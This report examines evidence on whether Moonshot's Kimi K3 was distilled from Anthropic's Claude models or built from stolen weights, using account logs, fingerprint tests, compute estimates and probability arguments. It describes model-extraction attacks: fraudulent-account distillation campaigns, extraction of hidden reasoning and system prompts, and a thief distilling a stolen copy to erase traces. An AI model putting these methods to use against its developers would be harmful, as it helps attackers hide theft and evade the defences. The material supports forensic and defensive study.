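| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes public, according to Xian |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases a preview of K3 (Xian gives 15 July) |
| 17 July | K3 calls itself Claude in four of ten answers |
| 20 July | The Claude claims have stopped |
| 22 July | Kratsios makes his accusation |
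| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights |
| 8 September | Three American agencies repeat the accusation |

ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) also dates Fable's public release to 1 July and reports doubts that large-scale distillation was possible in the time available. But Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, is dated 9 June. If outsiders could use the model from that date, Moonshot had up to 37 days to distill it instead of 15.

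Xian is right that nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in 15 days, but Kratsios claimed only that Moonshot had used Fable in developing K3. That could mean a late stage of post-training, which takes much less time. In the experiment on names, one pass of training on 1,000 answers was enough to change what a very large Qwen model called itself. Collecting answers from a new model can also start at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company MiniMax, already running a distillation campaign, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot could also have continued training K3 between the preview and the release of the weights.

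Fifteen days is therefore too short for Fable to be the source of most of K3's abilities, but Fable could still have contributed at the end. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, Fable could have added even less. According to Willison, Moonshot's own test results showed K3 mostly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5. One might expect those results whether K3 had learned a little from Fable or nothing.

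Earlier Claude models could have contributed far more to K3 than Fable, because Moonshot had much longer to use them. The weakness of the Fable claim therefore doesn't show whether K3 learned from Claude.

### What the account records show

The best evidence that Moonshot used Claude's answers comes from the records of the accounts that requested them. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says the metadata of some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

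The figures in Anthropic's September report were much larger:

| Company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
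| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Attributing requests to a particular company is harder than such precise totals suggest, because the rivals reached Claude through resellers that served many customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Anthropic also found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To rely on a total, an examiner would need to know how Anthropic divided shared traffic between companies.

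The American government has since made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* dates the advisory to 8 September. The agencies claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train the earlier Kimi K2.

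The advisory's passage on Moonshot gives no quantities or samples that an outsider could check, though the agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out at the beginning of 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for download, so an entry on the list doesn't always imply covert access.

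Anthropic's own account does not clearly support the claim about Fable. Its September report says that only one of the misuse cases it covers, a distillation case, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That case appears to be a campaign by Zhipu, which tried to distil Fable's computer security skills and gave up. For Moonshot, the report names only Opus. Moonshot could have obtained Fable's answers from a reseller or through another company's cloud service without Anthropic recognizing the customer. But Anthropic, which has the best view of Fable's traffic, did not publicly repeat the government's most specific accusation.

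The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three named in February had responded by publication, and ASCII.jp found no official comment from Moonshot on Kratsios's claim in July. Beijing had earlier called such accusations groundless, according to The Insider. The most direct reply from inside Moonshot is Xian's post, which disputes the timing for Fable but doesn't address the millions of alleged exchanges with older Claude models.

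Even perfect logs would mainly show that a company collected answers, not that it trained its product on them or that the training made much difference. Some of the exchanges in Anthropic's totals had other purposes. Moonshot forwarded some requests to serve its customers, Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used it to judge and clean data. Anthropic says its research found that distillation could substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which makes an effect on K3 plausible. Only Moonshot could measure that effect, by training K3 with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results.

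Logs can occasionally provide much better evidence of use than a count of exchanges. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation program and to launch and monitor training runs. Requests of that kind could show which data went into which model.

Nothing in these accusations suggests that Moonshot took Claude's weights. If Anthropic later suspected that it had, the evidence of distillation would make the theft harder to prove. An investigator might start by thinking theft and distillation equally likely, and judge heavy querying three times as likely from a distiller as from a thief who already had the weights. With these invented figures, the query logs alone would lower the probability of theft from 50 to 25 per cent.

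## Theft followed by distillation

A thief who expects an investigation can run the stolen model privately, train a new model on its answers, starting from random weights, and release only the new model. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that distillation through a public service circumvents the defences that companies have built around their weights. Distilling from a stolen copy avoids the service's defences as well, because the developer cannot log the thief's requests or ban its accounts. The thief has to pay for a full training run, and the new model may be less capable than the original, but most of the technical evidence of theft disappears.

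### What the tests would report

| Test | Altered copy of the stolen weights | Student taught from the stolen weights | Student taught through the public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Related | Independent | Independent |
| Random starting values | The owner's | The rival's own | The rival's own |
| Similarity of answers | Usually high | Raised | Raised |
| Secret response to a rare prompt | Present unless removed | Mostly absent | Mostly absent |
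| Owner's request logs | Nothing | Nothing | Heavy querying, unless the rival bought transcripts |

Only the public service's logs can distinguish a model distilled from a stolen copy from one distilled through the service, because only the second requires queries to the service. A thief can remove that difference by also running a modest distillation campaign through the service, and could then admit to distillation, the lesser offence.

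The first row follows from Zhu and colleagues' definition, which counts a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. The third row is less certain. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small students on a larger model's answers to 1,000 prompts. They then tested the students with DuFFin, a published test that looks for a shared origin in a model's replies. DuFFin recognized students made by one distillation method, but did not consistently rank those made by two others above unrelated models. By extrapolation, a student trained on millions of answers would probably be easier to recognize.

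The table also assumes that the thief trains its student on text alone. According to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), someone with full access to a teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, attention scores and hidden states, which are the lists of numbers passed between layers. Matching the hidden states could expose the theft. When Zhu and colleagues replaced single layers of a Llama 2 derivative and trained the replacements to imitate the originals, the replacements still matched Llama 2. A student trained to imitate its teacher's hidden states in every layer might match too, and a customer of a text service could not have trained it that way. But the experiment covered only single layers inside an otherwise intact model, and a careful thief would train the student only on text.

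### How leaks limit the evidence

If the thief was careful, the investigator has to look for signs that the student learned something the public service could not have taught it. The value of such a sign depends on how else the rival might have obtained the material. Let ℓ be the probability that a rival without the weights got it by another route, and a the probability that a student trained on it shows the sign. If coincidence is negligible, the likelihood ratio for the stolen teacher against the public one is

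a / (ℓa) = 1/ℓ.

If the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 10, however exact the match. An investigator who initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the teacher was the stolen model and a 95 per cent chance that it was the public one would raise the probability of the stolen model to about 34 per cent. If the chance of a leak were 1 per cent, that probability would rise to 84 per cent.

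### Versions the owner never released

A laboratory saves many versions of a model during training and releases few of them. If a thief steals an unreleased version and distills it, the student model may resemble that version more than any version the laboratory released.

An owner could check this by adapting the test of Nikolić and colleagues, with the released versions as controls. Suppose the suspect agrees with the unreleased version on 44 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest released version on 40 per cent. The test's formula gives a p-value of about 0.0008. However, two versions of one model are closely related, and post-training might make a student of the released version more like the unreleased one. The owner would need to train students on the released versions and measure how often that happens. This is a reasonable extension of a tested method, but its error rate in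 this use is unknown.

A suspect model might instead reveal a fact, such as the codename of an unreleased model. This is much weaker evidence, because someone who changes jobs can remember a codename or a training recipe, but not how a model completes 3,000 random prompts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that researchers often move from laboratories with a lot of computing power to ones with less, for example from OpenAI to Mistral.

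Outsiders may also have used the unreleased version. Companies share early models with customers and testers, and Miqu leaked from a customer. The owner therefore needs a list of everyone who had access to that version.

### Reasoning and answers that the service withholds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their developers often show customers only a summary. A rival's model that reproduced the withheld reasoning would seem to have learned from a source other than the public service.

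The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that researchers put 90 questions to several open-weight models and also gave them the opening words of closed models' reasoning. For some prompts, Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thinking Machines' Inkling and a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude Opus. The researchers say the work "cannot causally establish distillation", and Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

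Stolen weights are an unlikely explanation, because the resemblance to both models would require two separate thefts. A simpler explanation is that hidden reasoning leaked through the companies' services. Anthropic claims that Moonshot got Claude to output reasoning that is normally hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort in July 2026, whose operators neither broke OpenAI's encryption nor compromised a database. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were central to it. But the logged requests peaked on 24 and 25 July, after K3's preview, so that campaign can explain little of what the preview model had learned.

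In October 2026 the security company Xint disclosed that a flaw in an OpenAI service had let hidden reasoning be carried from one model to another and read by outsiders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The flaw had already been fixed, but it shows that a rival can evidently get supposedly private material without stealing a model's weights.

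The chance of a leak also depends on when the reasoning was produced. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes internal tests in which automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures suggest that reasoning from the newer model would be better evidence than reasoning from the older one, although they are not the probability that a particular rival obtained anything.

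A student model's performance is a poor substitute for a textual match as evidence that it was trained on a teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model, one on a teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what ordinary users see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial fine-tuning. After further training, it did better only at the highest amount of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower amounts. An investigator could not tell from such scores which copy had seen the hidden reasoning.

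Filters around a public model may stop it from answering certain requests, but a thief can run the weights without them. If the suspect model answers those requests much as the unfiltered model does, it might have learned from a stolen copy. However, users sometimes get around filters, and a model distilled from permitted answers can also generalize to blocked requests. OpenAI warns that a model trained on harmless programming answers may pick up skills that apply to cyberattacks.

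Accusers sometimes cite the fact that a suspect model repeats the owner's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company sends to its model with each request. This is probably not evidence of stolen weights, since some developers publish their system prompts and users have extracted others. The service adds the prompt when the model runs, so a thief who took only the weights would not have the text unless the model had learned it in training. If anything, the repetition suggests that the text came from the public service.

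### Complete log-probabilities

It would be convenient if training on complete log-probabilities, which a service rarely reveals, made the thief's student recognizably closer to the teacher.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, trained students with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, giving them different amounts of information from a teacher with 8 billion. They measured how often the teacher would accept a token that the student proposed, and how far the student's confidence was from its actual accuracy:

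| What the student learned from | Tokens the teacher accepts | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Web text alone | 71.1% | 0.3% |
| Teacher's 12 most probable tokens | 73.0% | 4.7% |
| Teacher's 50 most probable tokens | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| 12 tokens drawn according to the teacher's probabilities | 73.2% | 0.2% |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 73.4% | 0.2% |

Students trained on the complete list did only 2.3 percentage points better than students with no teacher, and 0.4 points better than students given the top 12 tokens. The comparison did not include students trained on a teacher's written answers, so the gap between a thief's student and an ordinary distiller's remains unmeasured. But *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), an older study of small text models, also found that access to output probabilities was not crucial for copying a model's abilities.

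Training a student model on only the top few tokens teaches it that all the others are impossible, which makes it overconfident. An investigator who found this overconfidence would have some reason to suspect distillation from a service that reveals only the top few. Its absence would not point to theft, because a student trained on plain text lacks it too, and later training can change a model's confidence.

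Very rare tokens might separate the two routes better. Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 1 in 100,000. A rival working from text would need to see each token some 200 times to estimate the ratio of their probabilities to within about 10 per cent, which would take 20 million replies to the same prompt. A thief can calculate the ratio at once from the stolen model. If the suspect model reproduced thousands of such ratios more accurately than students trained on text do, the rival would have needed something close to the teacher's full probabilities.

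This argument is untested here, and it has practical problems. The investigator would need the suspect's own probabilities for those tokens, and post-training may have altered them. Carlini and colleagues also showed that outsiders could recover scores that a service did not report, although at a higher cost.

The rival's files could be more revealing than its model. If a court found stored tables of the owner's complete probabilities, the rival would have to explain how it got them from a service that returns 20 probabilities at a time. But the rival might not have kept such tables. Anshumann and colleagues estimate that storing the full probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with a vocabulary like Llama 3's. Sampling a dozen tokens per position takes far less space and, as the table shows, works about as well.

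### Closeness that the queries cannot explain

The owner can train student models on the same number of answers as were logged for the suspect. If the suspect is much closer to the owner's model than these students are, it must have had more material, better methods or a better starting point.

This comparison works only if a student's closeness to its teacher rises predictably with the number of answers its maker obtains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects a student's capabilities to depend partly on that number. But when Liu and colleagues tried four distillation methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, more queries did not reliably bring the students closer to their teacher. At 10,000, the students made by two of the methods had moved sharply away from the teacher's answers. The researchers scored closeness by similarity of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match,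 and six methods given 1,000 queries each scored between 0.073 and 0.349.

Even 10,000 is far below the millions of exchanges alleged against Moonshot, so a steadier trend might appear at larger scales. The results would still depend on the method and on the rival's own model. *"Yes, My LoRD."* (2024) found that students built on the weak OPT model copied commercial models noticeably less faithfully than students built on four stronger ones. A leading laboratory could therefore get closer to the owner's model with fewer queries than the owner's experiments would predict.

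Unlimited access to the stolen model also does not guarantee that a student will match it unusually closely. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often matched their teachers poorly even when both had the same capacity, and sometimes disagreed with them on the examples used for training. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) varied the amount of data in similar experiments and never reached complete agreement. If the same holds for large language models, a thief's student may not match its teacher closely enough to look suspicious.

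The number of logged queries is uncertain too. OpenAI first counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July. According to Хакер's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), further investigation found similar activity from 15,000 users, but OpenAI could not say that all the operators had links to Moonshot. Purchased conversations never appear under the buyer's name, and Tom's Hardware calls them an "elusive vector".

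An owner can avoid the problem of attribution by counting every relevant answer its service ever gave to anyone. For a popular model, the total would be far too large to rule anything out, but it might be useful for a rare language or specialized subject in which the service had answered only a few thousand requests.

### Resemblance before the release

If the rival's model already resembled the owner's before the owner's was available to the public, the resemblance cannot have come from the public service or from resold logs of it. That leaves people with early access, such as staff, contractors and preview customers. The owner can list and question them, so the chance of a leak is easier to estimate here than for hidden reasoning.

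Published weights are good evidence for dating a model because other people will have downloaded copies, but a service can change overnight under the same name, as K3's apparently did. The owner's release date may also be disputed, as with Fable 5. The theft must have happened early enough for the thief to train a student model before the rival's model appeared.

The most likely innocent explanation is that the suspect was distilled from one of the owner's older models. Successive models from one company often share training data and tendencies, so a student of last year's public version may look like a student of this year's secret one. The owner would have to show that the suspect resembles the new model in ways that students of the old one do not, which it can test by distilling its own older models. If the rival published its model first, the owner's later model may instead have learned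 from the rival's answers, directly or through text on the web. The owner can answer that objection only by disclosing its training records.

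## Capability that seems too great for the known compute

The tests described so far compare the suspect model with the owner's. An accuser can also argue from the rival's resources, without comparing the models at all. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of calculation, known as compute and measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications). The argument runs as follows:

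1. Reaching a certain capability by a certain date takes at least a certain amount of compute.
2. The rival had less than that.
3. The rival therefore got the capability from somebody else's work.

Chinese developers are obvious targets for this argument. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six months.

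### How much compute a capability needs

The first premise requires knowing the minimum compute needed to reach a given capability, but published figures at best show how much compute developers used. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to look for the training method that needs the least compute, so the amount it used is weak evidence of how little a rival would need.

The minimum compute also falls as methods improve. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a rival that matches a leading model t months later needs only 1/r^(t/12) of the original compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which makes r about 3. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months puts r between 1.8 and 5.3.

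A company that is catching up may do better than this, because it can skip the approaches that failed for others and because gains from post-training don't show up in a measure of text prediction. The higher rates in this table are assumptions that show how much depends on r:

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Share needed to match a model six months later | Wait for a rival with a fifth of the compute |
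|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1/1.7 | 18 months |
| 6 times | 1/2.4 | 11 months |
| 16 times | 1/4 | 7 months |
| 60 times | 1/7.7 | 5 months |

If a rival with a fifth of the compute catches up in six months, that is a year sooner than expected at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, but slightly later than expected at the highest. An accuser who picks the lowest rate can make almost any rival that catches up quickly seem to have stolen the model.

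Moonshot's own figure is close to the low end. Its announcement of Kimi K3 claims that changes to the model's design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. Outsiders can't check the number, but they can see where part of the gain might come from. A mixture of experts needs compute only for the weights it uses on each token. K2 has 384 experts, against 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and uses eight of them at a time. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports Moonshot's finding that adding experts at a fixed compute budget consistently reduced the model's prediction errors.

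K3 goes further, using 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot's model card gives 2.8 trillion weights in total and 104 billion in use for each token, a ratio of about 27 to 1. A speculative forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a ratio of 8 to 1 is worth three times the compute of an ordinary model, and 30 to 1 six times. If that is right, this one design choice could have halved the compute K3 needed compared with a model at 8 to 1.

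The first premise is also hard to establish because accusers usually measure capability by benchmark scores, and matching a model's scores can take much less compute than matching its overall ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 towards popular benchmarks at the expense of broader ability, which he calls "benchmaxxing" (*Import AI 465*).

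### DeepSeek's six million dollars

The best-known dispute about compute concerns DeepSeek, which published its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, the following month. DeepSeek said training cost about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Some observers suspected that DeepSeek had chips it hadn't disclosed, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation from its models.

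The figure came from the technical report on V3, not R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated in the report that this covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the price of buying the chips and the staff's wages.

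A rough calculation can test whether those hours were enough. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each weight in use. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The main run took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip had to average about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. That is about 35 per cent of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, and half that share of its speed for the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Neither share is unusually high. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own claim. On these figures, DeepSeek did not need hidden chips or a stolen model to train V3.

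Later assessments mostly explained the low figure without calling it false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, for roughly the cost that the industry's usual savings would predict. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips during its history. That doesn't contradict the $6 million figure, because one run can use a small part of the working life of a company's chips.

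DePue's study of starting values matched V3 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but it cannot show whether DeepSeek used chips barred from sale to China. According to Financial Express, the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American export rules, while the H100 was already off limits to Chinese buyers.

The calculation can't detect distillation either, because training V3 would have taken the same number of chip-hours whether or not some of its 14.8 trillion tokens came from ChatGPT.

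### What outsiders know about a rival's chips

The second premise requires an upper limit on the rival's compute. Public sources mostly give lower limits, because they list only the chips that somebody has disclosed or discovered. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site and found that many developers say little about their hardware.

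An informed guess about a developer's compute can be far off, as it was for Moonshot's K3. Tencent Technology's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* noted that Moonshot hadn't disclosed the number or type of chips used for the main training run, or the number of tokens. It guessed that the company had several thousand chips equivalent to the Hopper generation but no large installation of the newer, Blackwell-based GB200 systems. Within weeks, Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* relayed an account by The Information that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, combining capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because none had enough alone. In November, DePue found that K3's starting values matched a GB200 or GB300.

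Chips outside China are even harder to count. 80,000 Hours describes renting foreign data centres as the largest source of American computing power for Chinese companies. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. An investigator who counted the chips on their company's premises would have missed this training run.

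Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* repeats claims that dealers dismantled servers in Southeast Asia and rebuilt them in China for DeepSeek. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers". Even sources that accept the claims differ on the number of chips. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* gives the number as several thousand, while Kasanmascheff gives The Information's figure as about 2,000.

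When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, he also alleged that it had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Both claims may be true, but Moonshot's access to those chips would weaken any argument for distillation that relies on its lack of chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Tom's Hardware) reports that renting such chips abroad appeared to be legal at the time, so Moonshot could have had legal access to them.

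### An estimate for Kimi K3

DePue's study also estimated how many chips the developers had used. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* gives 4,500 for K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Converting the K3 figure into compute requires several assumptions:

- The chips that generated K3's starting values also trained it.
- All 4,500 ran for two to three months, the period Financial Express reports.
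- They averaged 35 per cent of their rated speed, which is DePue's assumption for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.
- The rated speed is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Nvidia's figure for a GB200 chip working with 16-bit numbers.

Two months is about 5.2 million seconds and three months about 7.8 million, so the result is

4,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (5.2 to 7.8 million) ≈ 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training with 8-bit numbers at the same percentage of rated speed would double this.

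The estimate is less informative than it looks because DePue calculated how many chips Moonshot would have needed, from the model's size and an assumed amount of training text, rather than counting them. Converting the chips back into compute mostly gives back the assumed amount of text. With 104 billion weights in use, 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to between 33 and 49 trillion tokens, two or three times the 15.5 trillion that K2 trained on. If Moonshot had used only 15.5 trillion again, K3 would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

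The Vanguard reports that the study's researchers say they are not confident in their chip counts. Their main estimate for V4-Flash was 1,000 to 1,500 chips, but they allowed for a range of 250 to 4,500. The same relative uncertainty would put K3 between 5 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These are the most useful comparisons:

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 32 billion weights in use, 15.5 trillion tokens |
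| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion weights in use, 14.8 trillion tokens |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ | Chip estimate and the assumptions above |
| Leading American model (2026) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Estimate in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* |

K3 appears to have used seven to ten times as much compute as K2. Multiplying that by the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency gives an effective increase of 17 to 26 times, so on Moonshot's own account one would expect K3 to be a large improvement over K2.

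K3 used only about a fiftieth of the compute of the American model in the last row. An accuser could emphasize this gap, because The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent combination of tests, against 60 for Claude Fable 5. But the forum post says only that its figure "probably" applies to Anthropic's Mythos 5. K3's closest match on the index was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56, and Anthropic does not publish how much compute it used for that model, so the ratio that matters most is unknown.

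The estimate also covers only the main run. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, describes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success, spread over 51 million small virtual machines. Financial Express quotes the study as saying that the laboratories' total spending on restricted chips "is likely in the billions of dollars". Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* compares Chinese companies' whole research budgets for compute with the cost of their final runs. It matches each period of spending with the models released a quarter later, since companies spend the money months before a release. An investigator judging whether a rival could have built its model should start from the rival's whole compute budget.

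The choice of accounting method can also lead to another headline like the $6 million one. At 4,500 chips for 75 days, K3's run would have taken 8.1 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $24 million, while buying them at the study's price of roughly $70,000 each would cost about $315 million.

### The usual lag behind the frontier

Whether a rival's progress is surprising depends on how far behind rivals normally are. 80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in computer security. Clark quotes its conclusion that two recent open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.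 The gap was wider for long exercises in which a model must carry out a whole attack, so a single short test can make a rival look closer than it is.

Nearly every leading Chinese developer has released a model about five months after its American equivalent, so a lag of that length is not evidence of theft.

The accuser might reply that even the usual lag is too short. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. 80,000 Hours compares this to having four times as many chips.

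These numbers fit a simple rule. If a sixteenfold shortage of compute costs 13 months, then the frontier's effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, grows about 13 times a year (16^(12/13) ≈ 13). A rival with 1/k of the leader's compute should then trail by

12 × ln k / ln 13 months.

For k = 4, the calculated lag is six and a half months, which matches the actual lag of Chinese models. Distillation could explain the short lag, but so could a company having a quarter of its competitor's compute instead of a sixteenth. National totals don't rule this out, because they don't show how much compute one company used for one model. A small developer that puts most of its chips into a single training run can come much closer to the training compute of a large competitor, which also needs chips to serve hundreds of millions of users.

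The rule predicts that K3 would lag about 18 months behind a model with 50 times its compute. If both compute estimates were right, K3 would have arrived much earlier than predicted, and something other than compute would have helped Moonshot.

### What else could explain a jump

Stolen weights are only one kind of help that could explain such capability, and several others are better documented. Anthropic's account records, if accurate, show that Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers. Open research can also account for part of K3. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's paper on the earlier model, describes a design similar to the one DeepSeek had published for V3. It also reports that a training method called Muon substantially outperformed the usual one, AdamW, with the same compute and data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot built K3 with two further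 architectural changes, both of which it had already described publicly.

People carry knowledge too. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that a growing share of them stay there to work. An experienced researcher who joins a rival may know which training recipes failed, which can spare the rival many experiments. If the researcher brought confidential recipes, the former employer might have a complaint, but not about stolen weights.

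With the invented starting figures used earlier in the report (2 per cent for theft, 38 for distillation and 60 for independent development), a surprising jump in capability adds little to the case for theft. Suppose the probability of such a jump is 0.5 after theft, 0.5 after distillation and 0.1 after independent development. Observing it would raise the probability of distillation to about 73 per cent and that of theft to just under 4.

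The same result can also count as evidence of skill. K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". A leaderboard can't show whether he or an accuser is right, because it measures only what a model can do.

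### A more telling pattern

How a rival catches up may be more revealing than how far it gets. Extra chips and better methods usually improve a company's models in steps, some of which customers see. Distillation mainly improves the skills covered by the rival's queries to the owner's model. Stolen weights bring all the owner's skills at once, including those the rival never tried to develop.

An investigator should therefore take more notice if a company that had trailed by a year suddenly matched one particular model across unrelated skills, without releasing anything in between. The match should include skills with little commercial value, such as translation between two small languages or knowledge of an obscure branch of law, since a distiller would have had little reason to pay for answers about them. It should also include the model's weaknesses, since an independent model of similar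 overall strength would normally be better at some things and worse at others.

Suppose that a rival's previous model trailed the owner's by three months in programming, eight in mathematics and fifteen in Welsh, and the new one equals the owner's in all three. If the rival had caught up by using hidden chips, its new model would more likely still trail in Welsh. The investigator should choose which skills to compare before looking at the results, because a search through hundreds of tests will always turn up a few surprising matches.

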